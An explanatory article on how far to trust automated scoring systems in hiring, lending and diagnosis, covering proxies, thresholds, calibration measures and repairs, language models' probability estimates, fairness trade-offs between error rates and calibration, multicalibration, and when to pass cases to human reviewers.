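# How far to trust automated decisions about people in hiring, lending and medicine

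## What these systems judge, and how a score becomes a decision

Automated decision systems are computer programs that employers, lenders and hospitals use to make, or help staff make, decisions about individual people, such as whom to interview, who gets a loan or who needs treatment. To build most of these systems, developers gather records of past cases and fit a statistical model that links what an organisation knew about each person to what happened afterwards. They then apply the model to someone new. The output is usually a number, which a rule or a person turns into a yes, a no or a request for more information.

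Lenders have scored applicants in this way for decades, and the practice spread later to hiring and diagnosis. Language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, now do some of the same work without being trained on a dedicated record of past cases. How much of a decision an organisation can safely leave to a system depends first on what the score represents, which is often narrower than the question the organisation wanted to answer.

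### From a file to a decision

Suppose a company advertises for a payroll accountant and 400 people apply. Software converts the text of each résumé into fields such as employer, dates and qualifications. A search step retrieves the applicants whose fields or wording resemble the advertisement, hard filters drop anyone without a required certificate, and a ranking model ranks the rest. A recruiter opens perhaps the top 20. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 representative works, Zhao and Wei (2026) object to calling the output of such a system a "match score" because the phrase hides several decisions. They distinguish qualification (evidence that a person meets the job's criteria), preference (whether the candidate or the employer is willing) and selection (any filtering that materially affects who gets access to work).

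The employer cares about the target, which is good work after hiring. No such record exists for most past applicants, so developers often train the ranking model on a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the target, such as which profiles earlier recruiters clicked on or whom they invited. A click depends on how high the profile appeared on the screen and on the recruiter's tastes, as well as on whether the person could do the job. Zhao and Wei list this confusion between proxy and target among the persistent gaps in the field. They also point out that a good final score can conceal earlier failures. For example, if the parser garbles an accountant's résumé and the search step misses it, no measure of ranking quality will show the loss.

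To assess a loan application, the lender obtains the applicant's credit file, which lists debts, accounts and missed payments, and adds income and the size of the loan. The target is repayment, and the usual proxy is default under a fixed rule, such as payments 90 days overdue within a year or two. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on supervisors' workshops with 13 European banks that use AI. For credit scoring, these banks mainly use models made of decision trees. A tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed more than two payments or have debts above half their income, and gives each one an estimate based on how earlier applicants with the same answers behaved. None of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning after deployment, so the same file gets the same score until the bank replaces the model.

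According to the European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), an annex on the same workshops, staff generally make the credit decision with the model's support, but banks sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans. Banks also used "human in the loop" to mean very different things. At some, it meant only that a member of staff would explain the decision to a customer who asked.

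In medicine, a model trained on earlier mammograms can score a woman's breast screening image for the chance that it shows cancer. If the score is above a set threshold, the clinic calls her back for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy; otherwise she gets an all-clear, commonly after a radiologist has also looked at the image. The target is whether she has cancer on that day. The proxy is the label the developers attached to each training image, which may be a biopsy result, a radiologist's opinion, or the absence of a cancer diagnosis over the next couple of years. Other models work from patient records. For example, a hospital system can use a ward patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory values to alert staff to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its proxy may be a diagnosis code that staff entered for billing.

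### Reading a score

A risk score is a number that represents the estimated chance of an outcome. The table shows 100 invented loan applicants whom a model has sorted into three groups. It assumes we know how each applicant would behave if given the loan, which no real lender does.

| Score (estimated chance of default) | Applicants | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
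| 0.20 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The base rate, the share of the group in which the outcome occurs, is 20%. To turn scores into decisions, the lender needs a threshold, the score at which "approve" changes to "decline". If it declines everyone at 0.50 or above, it turns away 20 people, 10 of whom would have repaid. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, which here is 10 of 80, or 12.5%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses, which is 10 of 20, or 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 with the same model cuts the missed defaulters to 2 of 20 (10%) but turns away 42 of the 80 people who would have repaid (52.5%).

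Someone has to set the threshold by deciding how bad each kind of error is, because the data alone don't determine it. A lender that earns 1,000 on each repaid loan and loses 3,000 on each default breaks even at a 25% chance of default, so it should approve the middle group. If it loses 9,000 on each default, the break-even point falls to 10%, and it should reject the same 40 people. In hiring and medicine, a wrong "no" mostly harms the person who receives it.

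Base rates matter as much as error rates, especially in screening, where most people are healthy. If 10 people in 1,000 have a condition, a system that misses 50% of ill people and wrongly flags 12.5% of healthy people will flag 5 of those 10 and about 124 of the 990 others. Only roughly 4% of the people it flags are ill. In the loan table, with the same error rates, half of the flagged applicants were defaulters.

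Calibration and ranking accuracy describe the score itself, before anyone picks a threshold. A score is calibrated if, among people given a score of p, a share p have the outcome, as in every row of the table. Ranking accuracy, which statisticians abbreviate as AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random scores, 1 for a perfect ordering, and about 0.76 for the table.

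A score can be well calibrated without ranking people accurately, and it can rank them accurately without being well calibrated. If all 100 applicants get a score of 0.20 and exactly 20 of them default, calibration is perfect, but the ranking accuracy (AUC) is 0.5 and the lender cannot tell one applicant from another. If each future defaulter instead gets 0.90 and each future repayer gets 0.80, the ranking is perfect, but a lender that read the scores as probabilities of default would refuse everyone, including the 80 people who will repay. A vendor's high AUC is therefore not evidence that a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of default.

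### Three meanings of trust

Discussions of these systems use "trust" for three different things. The first is the system's judgment of a person, such as a score that marks an applicant as likely to repay. The second is the system's reliability, or how often its outputs are right. The third is reliance, or how far a loan officer or doctor acts on the output. Reliance is appropriate when it matches how often the system is right, which isn't the case when a lender's officers ignore an accurate model or everyone in a hospital follows a poor one.

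An automated system can judge a person's character without appearing to. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, give the example of a bank that asks an AI how much to lend to an applicant. The amount it suggests implies a level of trust in the applicant, even though nobody asked for a trust rating. They call this "emulated" trust and analyse it using a model from organisational psychology that is still the starting point for most work on the subject.

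That model comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. By this definition the lender trusts the borrower and the scoring model does not, because only the lender has money at stake. The definition also applies only when people see the other party as acting with a will of its own. It therefore fits a radiologist's dependence on image software badly, which is a good reason to call that dependence reliance.

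Trustworthiness, in their account, belongs to the person on the receiving end, and it has three parts:

- Competence, which they call ability, is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a specific domain. It does not carry over: a firm may trust an analyst with figures and still keep the analyst away from an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the person seems to want to do the other party good, apart from any profit motive. Their example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague with no duty or reward to do so.
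- Integrity is adherence to principles that the other party finds acceptable. Consistency alone is too little, since someone may be consistently self-serving.

Each part is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the other two, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. Trust also depends on the person doing the trusting, because some people trust strangers more readily than others. Mayer and colleagues derived the three parts from 23 earlier accounts, which each named between one and ten characteristics, and they offered their claims as propositions for others to test. They were considering two people in an organisation who would get to know each other over time. They proposed that integrity would matter most early in the relationship, because third parties can vouch for it, while evidence of benevolence builds up only through direct dealings. Automated systems mostly handle strangers.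 A credit file contains third-party reports of whether a person kept their promises, and almost nothing about their goodwill.

They also distinguish trust from prediction. Employees can predict that a boss will punish anyone who brings bad news, but that doesn't make them trust the boss. Outside controls can also produce cooperation without trust. A lender that holds a house as security needs much less trust in the borrower than one that holds nothing. A default score is a prediction, and it is useful to a lender whether or not it reflects the borrower's character.

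### Where the sectors differ

Lenders estimate whether a borrower will repay, usually without separating the means to pay from the habit of paying. A borrower who loses a job and one who never meant to pay are recorded as the same event. Employers estimate how well someone will work in one domain, so competence comes first, but those filling posts that involve cash, keys or vulnerable people also want some estimate of honesty, for which a résumé is weak evidence. In diagnosis, the clinician or system estimates a bodily state, such as whether a tumour is present, and the patient's trustworthiness matters only when deciding how far to believe their account of pain, drinking or missed doses. Software uses that account if it takes in clinical notes or the patient's own words, but not if it works from the scan alone.

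Some errors also take much longer to discover than others. A lender learns of a bad loan within months, when the borrower misses payments, and can record the date and amount of each one. If it wrongly refuses a borrower, it has no repayment record to reveal the mistake, though a loan from a competitor may later appear in the credit file. This is the problem of selective labels, in which an organisation has outcome records only for the people it accepted, hired or tested.

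Feedback on decisions is worse in hiring. Employers learn slowly about the people they hire, through supervisors' ratings that are themselves opinions, and almost never learn about the people they reject. Zhao and Wei therefore do not treat a better result on a platform's private logs as proof of better hiring or job performance. In medicine, a second test often corrects a false alarm within weeks, though the patient has to undergo it. A missed disease can take years to surface, perhaps at another hospital, but it usually does, because illness progresses in people the system passed over as well as in those it flagged. Medicine therefore has a way to check its negative decisions, which employers and lenders mostly lack.

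### Purpose-built models, language models and how common they are

Developers trained each of the credit and mammogram models described so far on past cases of one task with recorded outcomes, so its scores have a definite meaning and anyone with new outcomes can check them. A general language model is trained to predict text. When a recruiter pastes in a résumé and asks for a rating out of ten, the model produces the rating as text, and the number need not be based on records of how past hires performed. The rating may still be a good judgment, but the user has to establish that separately for each task.

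Ten of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops used AI for credit scoring, but none used generative AI for it. They cited development time, cost and trustworthiness. Recruitment has moved faster. Zhao and Wei describe language models that extract unstated requirements from job advertisements, re-rank shortlists and explain how a candidate meets each criterion. They also describe "recruiting agents" that search the web for candidates and choose their next step from what they find. None of the 40 works they selected establishes that such a system can safely make the final employment decision. They chose the works purposively, so this finding may not hold for the rest of the literature.

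Most figures on adoption count AI of any kind, not only tools that judge people. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used it in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. The data are unweighted, and the published sample size is 1,908 people in the text but 1,722 in the method note. Much of the use is clerical, such as scheduling interviews and writing advertisements, although SHRM (2026) also lists résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses. The share of employers that let software score applicants must therefore be below 27%, by an unknown margin.

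The headline figures for finance are much higher. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) put the share of EU banks deploying AI at 92%, and an ECB speech in February 2026 put it above 85% for the large banks under European supervision. In October, Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) reported that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority had found 86% of British financial firms using AI. All three figures include chatbots, coding tools and fraud alerts.

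The figures for credit itself are lower. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts credit risk modelling at 54%, but that includes pilots. A rougher estimate based on the ECB annex is lower still. Its ten credit-scoring banks were about 67% of the large banks that had reported such systems in live use, which implies a total of around 15. Singh and colleagues report that 110 large banks filed data for 2024. If both counts come from the same round of reporting, about one large bank in seven had an AI credit-scoring system in production, although nearly all of them used AI. None of these surveys covers hospitals, so they don't measure how often a diagnosis begins with a model's output.

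## What calibration guarantees, and what it cannot

A rule such as "decline anyone above a 25% chance of default" works only if the scores are calibrated. To put that condition formally, let S be the score and let Y be the outcome, equal to 1 if the person defaults and 0 if they repay. The score is calibrated when, for every value s that the system gives out,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) point out in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that calibration is always defined for a particular population, so a model may be calibrated for one bank's customers and badly miscalibrated for another's. The guarantee also applies only to the people who share a score as a group, and does not determine one correct score for an individual. In the earlier loan example, two calibrated models give an applicant from the safest group different scores, 0.05 and 0.20.

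### Measuring calibration

Suppose a second model sorts the same 100 loan applicants into the same three groups but attaches different numbers to them.

| Stated score | Applicants | Would default | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 40 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. If the score is calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here two of the three points lie below it, so the model overstates the risk for those two groups. Real scores take hundreds of values, so analysts first sort people into bins, often ten of equal width, and plot one point for each bin.

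Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the share of people in each bin:

ECE = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.10.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin, which makes the expected calibration error (ECE) too low, while chance tends to push it up. If 20 people each have a 50% chance of default, 8 or 12 defaults would be unremarkable, but either would produce a gap of 0.10 in that bin even if the score were perfectly calibrated.

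The Brier score is the average of (s − y)², the squared difference between each person's score and their outcome, so lower is better. When everyone in a group has the same score, it splits exactly into three terms:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared gaps, 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.022. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed rates spread around the base rate of 0.20, which is 0.2 × 0.30² + 0.4 × 0² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.027. Uncertainty is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, and no model can change it because it depends only on the base rate. Resolution is subtracted from the other two terms, so the total is 0.022 − 0.027 + 0.16 = 0.155.

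Assigning every applicant a risk of 0.20 would score 0.16, and the original, calibrated model scores 0.133. The second model separates applicants just as well as the original, but its inaccurate risk estimates lose about four-fifths of that improvement. At the earlier break-even point of 25%, the lender should approve the middle group, but because the model puts their risk at 0.30, the lender refuses all 40 and forgoes a profit of 8,000.

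A Brier score means little until one compares it with the uncertainty term, which is the score from forecasting the base rate for everyone. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* gives an average of 0.0838 for models that predict which of 18 pathogens a patient carries, only about 1% better than the 0.0847 from forecasting each pathogen's base rate. The model in *Early Risk Stratification for 30-Day Mortality After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* has a worse score, 0.186, but improves on its base-rate score of 0.22 by 15%.

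### Repairing a score

A lender that finds such a gap rarely has to rebuild the model, because it can keep the ranking and correct the numbers. Platt scaling does this with two parameters. The analyst takes people with known outcomes whom the developers kept out of training, converts each score into log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and fits

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

by choosing the a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable. Converting back gives the new score. A calibrated score returns a = 0 and b = 1. As *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) explains, a slope b below 1 indicates that the original scores were too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they were too cautious. The intercept a moves all the scores up or down together. For the second loan model, the fit gives roughly a = −0.88 and b = 0.67,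 which turns 0.80, 0.30 and 0.05 into 0.51, 0.19 and 0.055.

Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. The analyst sorts people by score, groups those with the same score and calculates each group's observed rate. Wherever a group has a higher rate than the group just above it, the analyst merges the two and gives both their combined rate, repeating until the rates never fall as the score rises. On the loan table this returns exactly 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. Because the method assumes so little, it can also fit noise. *Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (2026) summarises comparative studies in which either method may perform better, with isotonic regression doing better especially when the calibration set is large.

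Neither method adds resolution, since both work only from the score. When the ranking is already good, recalibration may be enough. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) examined three cancer survival models that ranked patients well but failed calibration tests on most splits of the data. Platt scaling largely corrected their probabilities at the time horizon tested and left the ranking unchanged. But a correction has to be tested on people who weren't used to fit it. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), recalibration greatly improved a risk score for childhood appendicitis, but the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same patients, and they rightly call the improvement "apparent".

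### When the population changes

Recalibration relies on future cases following the same pattern as past ones. Suppose the lender corrects its scores to 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, and then a recession doubles every group's odds of default. The true rates become 0.67, 0.33 and 0.095. Ranking accuracy stays at about 0.76, so anyone who monitors only ranking accuracy will miss the change. The lender keeps approving the middle group at a stated risk of 0.20 and loses about 333 on the average loan to that group.

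*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) measured this kind of failure in intensive care. The researchers used records from one hospital to fit Platt scaling to a model that predicts patient deaths. In later tests at the same hospital, the ECE fell from 0.17–0.19 to 0.010–0.015, and the calibration slope was 0.90–0.98, close to the ideal of 1. In a database drawn from other American hospitals, the slope was 0.72, which means the predictions were again too extreme. The correction still roughly halved the Brier score there, from 0.174 without it to 0.088 with it. The researchers nonetheless conclude that each new setting needs its own recalibration.

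For lenders, the change comes over time as well as from place to place. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) calls drift across economic cycles the dominant way deployed credit models fail, and notes that a test on one fixed set of loans cannot detect it. Selective labels add to the difficulty because a lender that relaxes its threshold starts lending to people unlike those it used to fit a and b. It learns whether the correction holds for them only after they have borrowed.

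### Probabilities from language models

A language model can supply a probability in two ways. A user can ask it to state a number, or a developer can read the probability that the model assigns to an answer such as "yes" as its next piece of text (the token probability). Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models on questions about people in American census data, such as whether someone's income was above $50,000. Token probabilities ranked people well but were poorly calibrated, and in models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, they were overconfident. Asking those models to state a number gave clearly better calibration and slightly worse ranking.

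*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 31 datasets from finance, medicine, social surveys and other fields. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, against median ranking accuracies of 0.72 and 0.71. Often all of a model's scores for a task were too high, or all were too low, so it had picked out the right features of a person but got the overall level wrong. Performance also varied widely between questions in the same dataset. A lender that checks a language model's forecasts of missed payments therefore learns little about how well the model would forecast something else about the same borrowers.

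Newer models do better on some tasks and remain unreliable on others. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's estimates of whether learners would get the next step of a problem right with what the learners did. The estimates were too high by 0.33 on average, and by 0.47 when the model received more context about the learner. They were fairly stable across repeated runs, so consistency is not evidence of calibration. Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, asked GPT-5.6-Sol how long cancer patients would live. Its average error was often close to that of a statistical model trained on the same kind of patient, and was smaller for one set of prostate cancer patients. But it ranked patients less accurately by risk, underestimated survival more at longer horizons, and failed a formal calibration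 test in most combinations of cancer and hospital system.

Which model looks better can depend on the measure used. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared models on blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 had nearly equal Brier scores for their leading diagnoses (0.104 and 0.109), but their expected calibration errors were 0.25 and 0.08. A clinic that planned to act on the stated confidence would have reason to prefer Gemini, which it could not have learned from the Brier scores alone.

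The most encouraging result is from *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), in which GPT-6 Sol was correct whenever it stated a probability of at least 0.90. It did so on nearly all of the specialty examination questions but on only 44% of the 52 diagnostic cases. The paper also tested "decision models", which are built to attach a probability to each answer, and found that good calibration on the examination did not carry over to the cases. The probabilities stated by small, locally run models barely separated right answers from wrong ones. This fits the broader pattern in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), which found that models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, with some underconfidence on the easiest.

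Other models have this problem too. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* fitted the Platt formula to several models' forecasts of who would screen positive on a questionnaire. On the main test set, the intercepts for GPT and Gemini were −0.95 and −1.21, so a stated 50% corresponded to a real rate of roughly 28% for GPT and 23% for Gemini. An ordinary logistic regression was further off, at −1.39. XGBoost, a purpose-built model made of decision trees, had the best probabilities overall. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested forecasts of how individuals answer opinion surveys and found that a simple lookup by demographic group gave the true answer a higher probability than the language model did.

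Recalibration usually helps if the user has outcomes from the same task. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B between 10 and 50 example patients and asked for forecasts of outcomes including death from sepsis. The raw token probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. After recalibration, the Brier scores were comparable to those of the best conventional models, which the researchers had left uncalibrated. Platt scaling, however, compressed the probabilities into a narrow range, which made them less useful for treatment decisions than the raw ones on two of the three datasets. Isotonic regression and a related method, beta calibration, did better. With so few patients, the corrected curves still varied considerably between samples.

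A classifier can be well calibrated over a whole population and still give wrong estimates of the gaps between groups. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) examines a task many auditors face, inferring people's race from their names. GPT-4o's token probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.16 for voters in Florida, while a simple classifier trained on GPT-4o's own labels reached 0.03. But when the researcher used the classifier to estimate racial gaps in turnout and income, the uncertainty intervals contained the true gap in only five of twelve cases.

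In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided the noise of real outcomes by inventing cases whose true probabilities they could compute. One set is made up of short credit memos about companies, each with a known chance of default, which might be 12.3%. With 25 labelled examples, Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true default probabilities, and further examples improved the estimates of Jev, a decision model. Because the cases are artificial and concern firms, the results show more about what models can learn from examples than about how they would judge a real borrower.

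All of these repairs depend on recorded outcomes, and employers have few of them. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on résumés and found that numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass/fail judgments. That makes a score useful for comparing candidates, but an employer cannot infer from a score of 65 how likely a candidate is to do good work. Before anyone can calibrate the score, the employer has to decide which outcome it should predict and then record that outcome.

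### Why error rates differ between groups

A score can be calibrated for a whole population and still be miscalibrated for men and women separately, or for different ethnic groups. It seems reasonable to require that a score be calibrated within each group, and equally reasonable to require that both error rates be the same in every group, so that a person's group does not affect the risk of a wrongful refusal or the chance of a missed default. When the groups' base rates differ, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both requirements, although a lender can often equalise one error rate by letting the other differ between groups.

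The argument began with COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Defenders of COMPAS replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that the second finding leads to the first when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, as the recorded rates did here (51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants).

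The proof needs one more quantity, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Take N people with base rate p. The system correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

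FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a model has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate in two groups, but the groups have different base rates, its false positive rates must also differ. For example, if the model has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 loan applicants, its false positive rate will be higher in the group with the higher base rate.

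| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 | 100 |
| Would repay | 700 | 900 |
| Flagged, would default | 180 | 60 |
| Flagged, would repay | 120 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 17.1% | 4.4% |

A flagged person has a 60% chance of default in either group, and the system catches the same share of defaulters in both. Yet a person who would repay is almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. The lender can lower A's false positive rate to 4.4% while keeping the 60% chance of default among those flagged, but the system then catches only about 47 of A's 300 defaulters. If the lender instead sets A's false positive and false negative rates equal to B's, a flagged person has an 85% chance of default in A and a 60% chance in B.

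PPV depends on where the lender puts the threshold, and Chouldechova notes that even a calibrated score can have unequal PPVs. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a result about the scores themselves. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
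- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have equal base rates. The core of the argument takes a few lines. Call the average score x for people who would repay and y for people who would default, in both groups alike. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its base rate p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x. Rearranged, this is

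x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which nearly meeting the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a loan officer who assigns probabilities by judgment.

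Better information reduces the conflict. If the lender in the example raised its PPV to 0.9 and cut its FNR to 0.1, the false positive rates would be 4.3% and 1.1%, and the gap between them would fall from 12.7 percentage points to 3.2.

### Which standard to prefer

Calibration within groups matters to the person who has to act on the score. If 0.20 means a 20% risk for women and a 30% risk for men, a loan officer who knows this has a reason to treat men and women with the same score differently. Kleinberg and colleagues regard the property as crucial for that reason, but they don't claim that it settles whether a score is fair.

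Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, add that unequal error rates can arise without any unfair treatment. They imagine a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives a 0.8 chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 0.2 for each of ten days in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were as good as they could be, because nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones in advance. Yet the first city's mayor can complain that its sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days. Their medical example is Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering this group's risk estimates to equalise error rates would mislead the people the test is meant to help.

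Supporters of equal error rates argue that a reliable borrower in group A has done nothing to deserve a higher risk of refusal than a reliable borrower in group B. Chouldechova shows that if a policy penalises everyone who is flagged, the average penalty for innocent people differs between the groups by the size of the penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If the lender charges flagged borrowers 500 extra, reliable borrowers in group A pay about 63 more on average than those in B. Past discrimination may also have shaped the base rates, for instance if lower pay made members of one group more likely to default. A recorded outcome such as a new arrest may depend on whom the police watch, and a score calibrated to that record reproduces its flaws. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that equalising error rates can be a deliberate form of "corrective discrimination", and that some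 settings call for it.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about why the base rates differ and what happens to people who are flagged. When a flag leads to a second scan, as in diagnosis, an accurate risk estimate helps the patient, and the argument for calibration is strong. When it leads to a refusal, the unequal errors fall on people who cannot show that the lender or employer was wrong about them. Even then, abandoning calibration would mean knowingly using false probabilities for at least one group. An organisation that thinks the burden of these errors is unjust can openly change the threshold or the penalty and keep the score calibrated.

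### Calibrated scores that ignore the evidence

Calibration within groups has its own weakness, because a lender can achieve it while ignoring differences between applicants in the same group. Suppose a lender gives all 1,000 people in group A a score of 0.30 and all 1,000 in group B a score of 0.10. Both scores are perfectly calibrated because they match each group's overall default rate. With a break-even point of 25%, the lender refuses everyone in A, including 700 people who would repay. If it had used the information behind the flags in the table, it could have approved the 700 unflagged people in A, whose default rate is 17.1%. Of those unflagged people, 580 would repay, but the lender refuses them because it gave the whole group the same score.

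Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration to rule this out. They fix a collection C of subgroups, which may overlap, such as every group defined by a combination of four recorded attributes. They call a score α-calibrated on a subgroup if, after setting aside at most a share α of its members, the average true probability among those with any given score v is within α of v. A score is α-multicalibrated if it is α-calibrated on every subgroup in C. C can include "members of A with steady income and no missed payments", and then the lender can no longer hide those people inside the group average.

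To produce such a score, the algorithm starts with a guess, such as 0.5 for everyone, and then repeats one step. It looks for a subgroup and a score level at which the average outcome differs from the average score by more than the tolerance, and shifts the scores of everyone in that subgroup at that level by the difference. It can correct any such gap, not only the largest. If 40 people have a score of 0.20 but the 20 self-employed among them default at 10% and the 20 employees at 30%, two corrections move the two groups' scores to 0.10 and 0.30. The algorithm stops when no gap exceeds the tolerance.

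The correction procedure always stops, because every correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. In a simpler version that checks only each subgroup's overall average, correcting an average that is off by at least α cuts the population's mean squared error by at least γα², where γ is the smallest subgroup's share of the population. The mean squared error starts at no more than 0.25, so if the averages are exact, there can be at most 1/(4γα²) corrections, or 1,000 if α is 0.05 and γ is 0.1. For the same reason, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. When it changes an existing model's scores by a large amount, the scores improve, which is not guaranteed when error rates are forced to be equal.

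The price is in data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a number of labelled cases proportional to

log|C| / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

is enough, where |C| is the number of subgroups. Adding subgroups is cheap, because squaring their number only doubles the requirement. Precision is expensive: halving α multiplies it by about 45, and making the smallest subgroup a quarter of the size multiplies it by 8. With α and γ both at 0.05 the formula exceeds a billion cases, so it is better read as a worst-case guarantee than as a plan for collecting data. Computing time also grows in proportion to the number of subgroups, and for some collections no method can do much better.

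An auditor needs roughly 250 people to estimate a default rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points. Checking ten score levels in one subgroup therefore takes about 2,500 people, and if the subgroup is 5% of borrowers, the full sample must include about 50,000. Smaller samples produce false alarms, because the auditor reports the largest error among many noisy estimates, one for each combination of subgroup and score level. Dai and colleagues found that the measured multicalibration error was above zero even when they used the true probabilities as the predictions.

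Developers have also begun applying the idea to language models. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) adjusts estimates of whether a model's answer is reliable so that they are calibrated within overlapping topics such as medicine and law. In decisions about people, the method can protect only those whom the recorded attributes can distinguish from others. If a lender has approved very few members of a group, or has no data that would distinguish the group's reliable borrowers, the group average may be the best calibrated score available.

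## When a system should decide and when it should pass the case on

A threshold sorts applicants into those a lender approves and those it declines. The lender can also pass a case to a loan officer, just as a clinic can order a second test. Whether passing the case on is worthwhile depends on the applicant's risk, the officer's accuracy and the cost of the officer's time.

### Pricing a second opinion

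The lender described earlier loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If it earns 1 and loses 9, approving an applicant whose chance of default is p earns (1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p on average. Declining earns 0, so the lender breaks even at a 10% risk.

Now add an officer who costs 0.1 per case and is right 80% of the time, for good and bad borrowers alike. The officer approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, so a review is worth

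0.8 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × 9p − 0.1 = 0.7 − 2.6p.

This is more than 1 − 10p when the risk is above about 4.1%, and more than 0 when it is below about 26.9%. Review is the best choice between those two risk levels.

| Risk of default | Approve | Decline | Review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.65 | Approve |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.57 | Review |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | 0.18 | Review |
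| 50% | −4.00 | 0 | −0.60 | Decline |

The 100 loan applicants from the earlier example had risks of 5% (40 people), 20% (40) and 50% (20). A lender that uses only the score approves the safest 40 and earns 20. One that ignores the score and sends everyone to the officer earns 18. A lender that automatically declines the riskiest 20 and sends the other 80 to the officer earns 30.

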